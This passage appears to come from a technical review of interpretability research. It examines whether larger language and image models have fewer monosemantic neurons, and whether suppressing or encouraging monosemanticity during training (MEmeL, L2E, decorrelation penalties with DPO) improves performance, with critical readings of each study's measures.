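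A unit's input and output descriptions often differ. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 215 autoencoder units in Gemma 2 2B for which they had found one description that passed an input test and another that passed an output test. The two descriptions named different concepts in 70.7% of cases. Most of these pairs were related, but in 7% of all cases the researchers could not establish any connection. For example, one unit responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". The percentages depend on how finely one separates concepts, and individual neurons may differ from autoencoder units.

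In one of the related pairs, a unit responds to text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. "Tourism" is the right name if the unit is used to detect such text, but amplifying the unit to make the model write about tourism would mostly make place names more likely.

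## Whether larger or better models have fewer monosemantic neurons

Researchers disagree about whether networks become less monosemantic as they grow, and whether that would improve their performance. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the decline of monosemantic neurons is a key reason larger models perform better. They compare a small network to a pupil who memorises the answers to ten integration problems, and a large one to an adult who has learned how to integrate. On this view, monosemantic neurons are a kind of rote memory, and suppressing them during training should improve a network.

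Other researchers report different patterns. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models need fewer neurons on average to represent a feature, though the trend varied between features. Yan and colleagues, who proposed feature decorrelation as a proxy for monosemanticity, found no consistent relation between monosemanticity and model size. They argue for encouraging monosemanticity. Dravid and colleagues found in 2026 that one group of neurons becomes more selective as models grow, while the rest do not.

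### Ablating one French neuron

The simplest evidence that monosemanticity declines with scale is the ablation result mentioned earlier, in which removing one French neuron raised the error on French by 8% in the smallest Pythia model but only 0.2% in the largest. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on three Pythia models and took the smaller effect in larger models as a hint of this decline.

However, their results also suggest that the neurons were similarly selective at every size, since switching them off raised the error mainly on French and much less on languages such as Dutch and Greek. The larger networks depended less on these neurons.

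The difference in neuron count could explain most of the difference in ablation effect. The larger model has 524,288 neurons, about 43 times as many as the smaller model's 12,288, and the effect of the ablation is 40 times smaller in the larger model. If both models spread the processing of French evenly over the same share of their neurons, removing one neuron would produce roughly this difference. The close match may be a coincidence, but it shows that the ablation results can be explained without a change in monosemanticity.

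The neurons that make up for the missing one could be other French neurons, neurons for something narrower such as French legal text, or polysemantic neurons. Only the last would support the claim that larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons. Ablating all the French-selective neurons together could test this. If the larger model then did as badly on French as the smaller one, its French neurons were probably compensating for each other.

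### Probing for the same features at every size

Gurnee and colleagues also compared their sparse probes across model sizes, reducing the number of neurons each probe used in steps from 256 to 1. As the models grew, programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons, while the results for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. The smallest models represented some of the simplest features, such as capitalisation, with the fewest neurons.

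Increasing a model's size may have two opposing effects on how monosemantic its neurons appear. Larger models may learn rarer features, and some features may get their own neuron only once the model is large enough. Larger models may also split features. For example, a small model may have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A one-neuron probe for capitals would then do worse on the larger model even though its neurons are more specific. A fixed list of features can therefore make a model look less monosemantic because its features are finer than those on the list.

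Wang and colleagues cite this study by Gurnee and colleagues as evidence that monosemantic neurons are "sparser" in larger models. But the greater sparsity that Gurnee and colleagues report means that fewer neurons are enough to detect a feature, which fits better with *more* monosemanticity. Their comparison also favors larger models, because it uses the best layer of each model and larger models have more layers and neurons to choose from.

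### Sampling neurons at random

In their 2025 follow-up, Wang and colleagues looked at typical neurons instead of the best ones. They drew 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models and found the label on which each neuron had the highest average $\phi$, the Monosemantic Scale. They then compared the scores on inputs with that label to the scores on all inputs, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

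$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{label}}(x)-F_{\text{all}}(x)\right|$$

$F(x)$ is the share of scores that are at most $x$. Suppose 70% of a group's scores are at most 1, but only 20% of the group's scores on the best label are. The gap at $x = 1$ is then 0.5, and $D$ is the largest such gap over all $x$.

$D$ fell as the models grew, whether the labels were natural languages, programming languages or document sources. The main exception was the smallest model on programming languages, where the probing results were also unusual. The False Killing Rate, the share of high scores on inputs without the neuron's best label, rose with model size.

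These results measure the share of neurons that respond strongly to one of nine labels. Suppose a small model has 300 language neurons among 12,288 and a large one has 3,000 among 524,288. The large model has ten times as many, but a random sample of 1,000 neurons from each would include about 24 language neurons in the small model and 6 in the large one. A neuron that responds only to chemistry would also lower the large model's measured share, because chemistry is not one of the nine labels. The test is reasonable evidence that language neurons make up a smaller share of larger models, but not that larger models have fewer of them.

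### Comparing weights

Yan and colleagues compared models using the product of weight norm and bias. By this measure, Pythia 410M is more monosemantic than Pythia 6.9B, but Pythia 1B is less monosemantic than Pythia 1.4B. GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL score higher than the smaller GPT-2 medium, while the still larger GPT-Neo 2.7B scores lower than all three.

Yan and colleagues conclude that there is no clear relation between model size and monosemanticity, and warn that differences in training data and methods make such comparisons unreliable. The measure also has the flaws described earlier, so the lack of a trend in these results is weak evidence that no trend exists.

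### Neurons that recur in independently trained models

Dravid and colleagues call the neurons that they matched between independently trained models Rosetta Neurons. In one experiment they compared pairs of Pythia models of the same size, trained on the same data from different random starting points:

| Model size | Neurons | Shared neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
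| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Across several families of language and image models, larger models had more shared neurons, but these made up a smaller fraction of all their neurons. The number of shared neurons grew roughly in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones. Untrained models had few shared neurons and no such trend.

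To measure selectivity in language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with every token in the vocabulary and calculated the kurtosis of the similarities, which is high if the neuron is strongly associated with only a few tokens. Average kurtosis rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the others. For image models, they showed GPT-5.4 each neuron's 20 most activating images and asked whether these had a single feature in common. The proportion that passed rose with model size among shared neurons and fell among the others.

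Some of this increase could be a selection effect. If selective neurons are more likely to recur, the top 5% of neurons will be more selective than the top 17%, even if the neurons as a whole have not changed. But taking a smaller top group would also leave more fairly selective neurons among the rest, so it cannot explain why the rest became *less* selective in image models.

Both measures are only proxies, as Dravid and colleagues acknowledge. The first concerns a neuron's outputs, and the second only its highest activations. They also ran a test with labels, using one shared neuron from Pythia 6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0.09 for a neuron that also activated on JavaScript but was not shared. We can't infer much about the average neuron from one hand-picked example, but it shows that a large model can contain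 a very selective neuron.

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which features compete for a limited amount of clean representation. The isolation $s_r$ of feature $r$ compares its signal in the neuron that represents it best with the interference from other features. A network with $N$ neurons chooses these values to maximise

$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

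where $\kappa$ is a constant and the importance $w_r$ falls with the feature's rank as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. The solution is

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,\qquad s_r=0\quad\text{otherwise}$$

and the cutoff $r_0$ grows roughly as $N^{1/\beta}$.

If $\beta=5/3$, the power is 0.6. If $r_0$ is also 1,000, the 100th most important feature has an isolation of about 45, and the 2,000th has none. With ten times as many neurons, $r_0$ rises to about 4,000, and their isolations rise to about 460 and 2. More features get a clean neuron, and those that already had one get a cleaner one. Most of the added neurons still encode mixtures because, under the model's assumptions, larger networks still represent more features than they have neurons.

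### Different answers for the same models

All of these measures have been applied to Pythia models, so differences between model families cannot explain why the results diverge:

| Measure | Neurons it covers | Result as Pythia models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Individual French neurons | Smaller effect |
| Sparse probing | The best neurons for each listed feature | Fewer neurons needed on average |
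| $\phi$ on labelled inputs | Random neurons | Weaker response to the best label |
| Weight norm times bias | All neurons | No consistent trend |
| Association with output tokens | Shared neurons and the rest | Shared neurons more selective, the rest not |

Most of these results are compatible, because a larger model can have more monosemantic neurons than a smaller one even though they make up a smaller share of its neurons. Each can also be more selective but have less effect on the output.

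It is still unknown whether larger or better models have a smaller share of monosemantic neurons once we count neurons for features missing from the labelled datasets. Tests based on those datasets leave such neurons out. Counting only neurons shared between models also misses some, since a monosemantic neuron in one model may have no counterpart in another.

### Why switching a neuron off can strengthen it

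Wang and colleagues also tested whether suppressing monosemantic neurons improves a network. The obvious method, replacing a neuron's activation with its average whenever $\phi$ is high, can backfire during training.

In their example, a neuron has an average activation of 1 and rises to 7 for cats. There are three ways to replace the 7 with a 1. Square brackets mark values that training treats as constants:

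$$\text{(a)}\ z'=[\bar z]\qquad \text{(b)}\ z'=z+[\bar z-z]\qquad \text{(c)}\ z'=-z+[\bar z+z]$$

In each case, later layers receive a 1 and have to learn to recognise cats from other neurons. The methods differ in their effect on earlier layers. The network did better when the value was 7, so training tries to raise $z'$, say from 1 to 2:

- With (a), $z'$ is a constant, so training has nothing to adjust and the neuron stays as it was.
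- With (b), the constant is 6. Raising $z'$ to 2 means raising $z$ from 7 to 8, so the neuron responds to cats *more* strongly.
- With (c), the constant is 8 and $z$ has a minus sign. Raising $z'$ to 2 means lowering $z$ from 7 to 6.

Wang and colleagues call (c) reverse deactivation and combine it with $\phi$ in a module named MEmeL. They measured how a single training step changed $\phi$ in an image network. On average, $\phi$ fell by 0.013% with reverse deactivation and by 0.003% without intervention, but rose by 0.017% with (a) and 0.044% with (b). The changes are tiny because the learning rate was very low, but their directions fit the argument.

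### Training against high scores

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models with each method, suppressing only the highest-scoring neuron at a time in each treated layer. The language model BERT was tested on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and three sizes of Swin Transformer on ImageNet:

| Model | Original | (a) | (b) | Reverse deactivation | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
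| Swin, small | 80.9 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| Swin, medium | 83.2 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| Swin, large | 85.1 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

The tuned version used the best of 25 combinations of how many neurons to suppress and how strongly. The original BERT scores come from the paper that introduced BERT, so suppression may not be the only difference between the two sets of results. Over three quarters of the untuned gain on GLUE came from two of GLUE's nine scores. On ImageNet, method (b) did almost as well as reverse deactivation even though it pushes $\phi$ in the opposite direction, so the gains there probably have little to do with lowering $\phi$.

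The 2025 follow-up moved from fine-tuning to training Pythia models from scratch. Reverse deactivation did badly there, lowering average zero-shot accuracy (without worked examples in the prompt) by 16% in the smallest model and 3.6% in the largest. It assumes that the neuron's original activation was useful, which is often untrue early in training. Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss for the 2% of activations with the highest $\phi$:

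$$\log\frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}=\log(z-\bar z)^2-2\log S$$

They treat the last term as a constant and drop it. The resulting method, L2E, selects activations by $\phi$ but penalises only their distance from the mean. Wang and colleagues trained each model for a tenth of the usual number of steps and compared L2E with dropout, an old technique that switches off random units during training. These are the relative changes in average accuracy on three sets of questions:

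| Model size | Dropout, no examples | L2E, no examples | Dropout, five examples | L2E, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | −0.4% | +2.3% | +0.4% | +4.7% |
| 410 million | +1.7% | +1.7% | −0.2% | +1.3% |
| 2.8 billion | +0.8% | +1.9% | +0.2% | +1.0% |

L2E did at least as well as dropout in every column, but the gains were small. In the two smaller models, over half of the gain without examples came from the ARC-Challenge questions, where every model scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. On the easier ARC questions, L2E lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic neurons may help with simple tasks but interfere with harder ones. That would fit their analogy with rote learning, but scores below chance are poor evidence about reasoning.

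### What the gains say about monosemanticity

The training experiments would support the hypothesis if the penalty mainly affected monosemantic neurons. But $\phi$ is high for any rare, large deviation, including in a neuron that responds to several rare features. Limiting these deviations could help just by stopping later layers from depending on a few extreme values. Dropout has a similar effect without using $\phi$, and it matched L2E in one of the six comparisons.

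Wang and colleagues confirmed that L2E lowered the threshold for the top 2% of $\phi$, especially in larger models. Each neuron's $\phi$ scores average about 1, so the lower threshold means that activations became less extreme relative to their usual spread. The researchers did not use labelled data to check whether the neurons came to encode more features.

These were also probably not neurons in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues applied L2E to the output of whole transformer blocks, which is the residual stream. They count 5,242,880 neurons in one layer of the largest model, which equals its 2,560 residual-stream coordinates multiplied by 2,048 token positions. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its coordinates may never have been monosemantic.

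A better test would use labelled data to find two groups of MLP neurons with equally high $\phi$, one monosemantic and one polysemantic, and penalise each group in a separate training run. If both runs improved the model equally, the benefit would come from limiting extreme activations. If only penalising the monosemantic group improved it, that would support the hypothesis.

### Encouraging monosemanticity instead

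Yan and colleagues made the opposite recommendation after studying direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In GPT-2 models, DPO raised the weight-based measure in early layers and lowered it in later ones. In Llama 2 7B, DPO increased feature decorrelation.

They then added a penalty that encourages decorrelation further:

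$$\left\lVert ZZ^\top-I\right\rVert_F^2$$

The rows of $Z$ are the activation vectors of different inputs, scaled to length 1, so the penalty is zero when all of them are perpendicular. GPT-3.5 judged whether the models' responses met the criteria for each task. The table shows the percentage that did, first with DPO alone and then with the penalty:

| Model | Avoiding toxicity | Reframing negative thoughts | Avoiding sycophancy |
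|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.0 → 56.0 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 11.1 → 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 30.0 → 43.0 | 69.5 → 75.8 | 68.0 → 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 56.0 → 57.0 | 78.3 → 84.2 | 13.3 → 17.8 |

These gains are much larger than those from suppressing high $\phi$. However, they depend heavily on which layer gets the penalty, and the best layer differs between tasks. The toxicity criteria also counted overly cautious replies as failures, which puts chat models that answer "sorry" at a disadvantage.

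The link to monosemanticity is again weak, because rotating a whole layer mixes its neurons but leaves decorrelation unchanged. Yan and colleagues themselves attribute the benefit to reduced overfitting. They argue that DPO can exploit superficial differences between the paired responses, and that the penalty pushes the model to use more varied information. An L1 penalty, which encourages sparse activations more directly, did worse than the decorrelation penalty in eight of the nine comparisons.

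The two sets of training experiments don't contradict each other, because they penalise different properties of the activations, in different models and for different tasks, and neither counts the features that a neuron encodes. Their results could conflict on the value of monosemanticity only if both sets changed it in the same model and measured performance on the same task.

### Robustness to noise

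Whether monosemanticity helps also depends on what counts as a better model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared ordinary image features with two kinds designed to be more monosemantic. One kind came from a sparse autoencoder, and the other from a network whose outputs could not be negative during training. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each set of features, replacing some of the training labels with wrong ones. These are the accuracies on a 100-class version of ImageNet:

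| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| 30% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| 60% | 54.9% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | 34.5% | 45.7% | 48.1% |

The more monosemantic features had no advantage when the labels were correct, but they were 11 to 14 percentage points ahead when 90% of the labels were wrong. They also held up somewhat better when the researchers added noise to the images or tested the classifiers on sketches.

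Zhang and colleagues measured monosemanticity by average class purity, the share of the images activating a unit that belong to its most common class. It was 1.0% for the ordinary features, 7.2% for the autoencoder and 12.3% for non-negative training. With 100 equally common classes, a unit that is active on every image scores 1%, whatever it encodes. The autoencoder and non-negative training both make units inactive on most images, which raises the score if the images that still activate a unit are at all alike. Even the best average is far from one class per unit, so the robustness may come from sparse activation as much as from monosemanticity.
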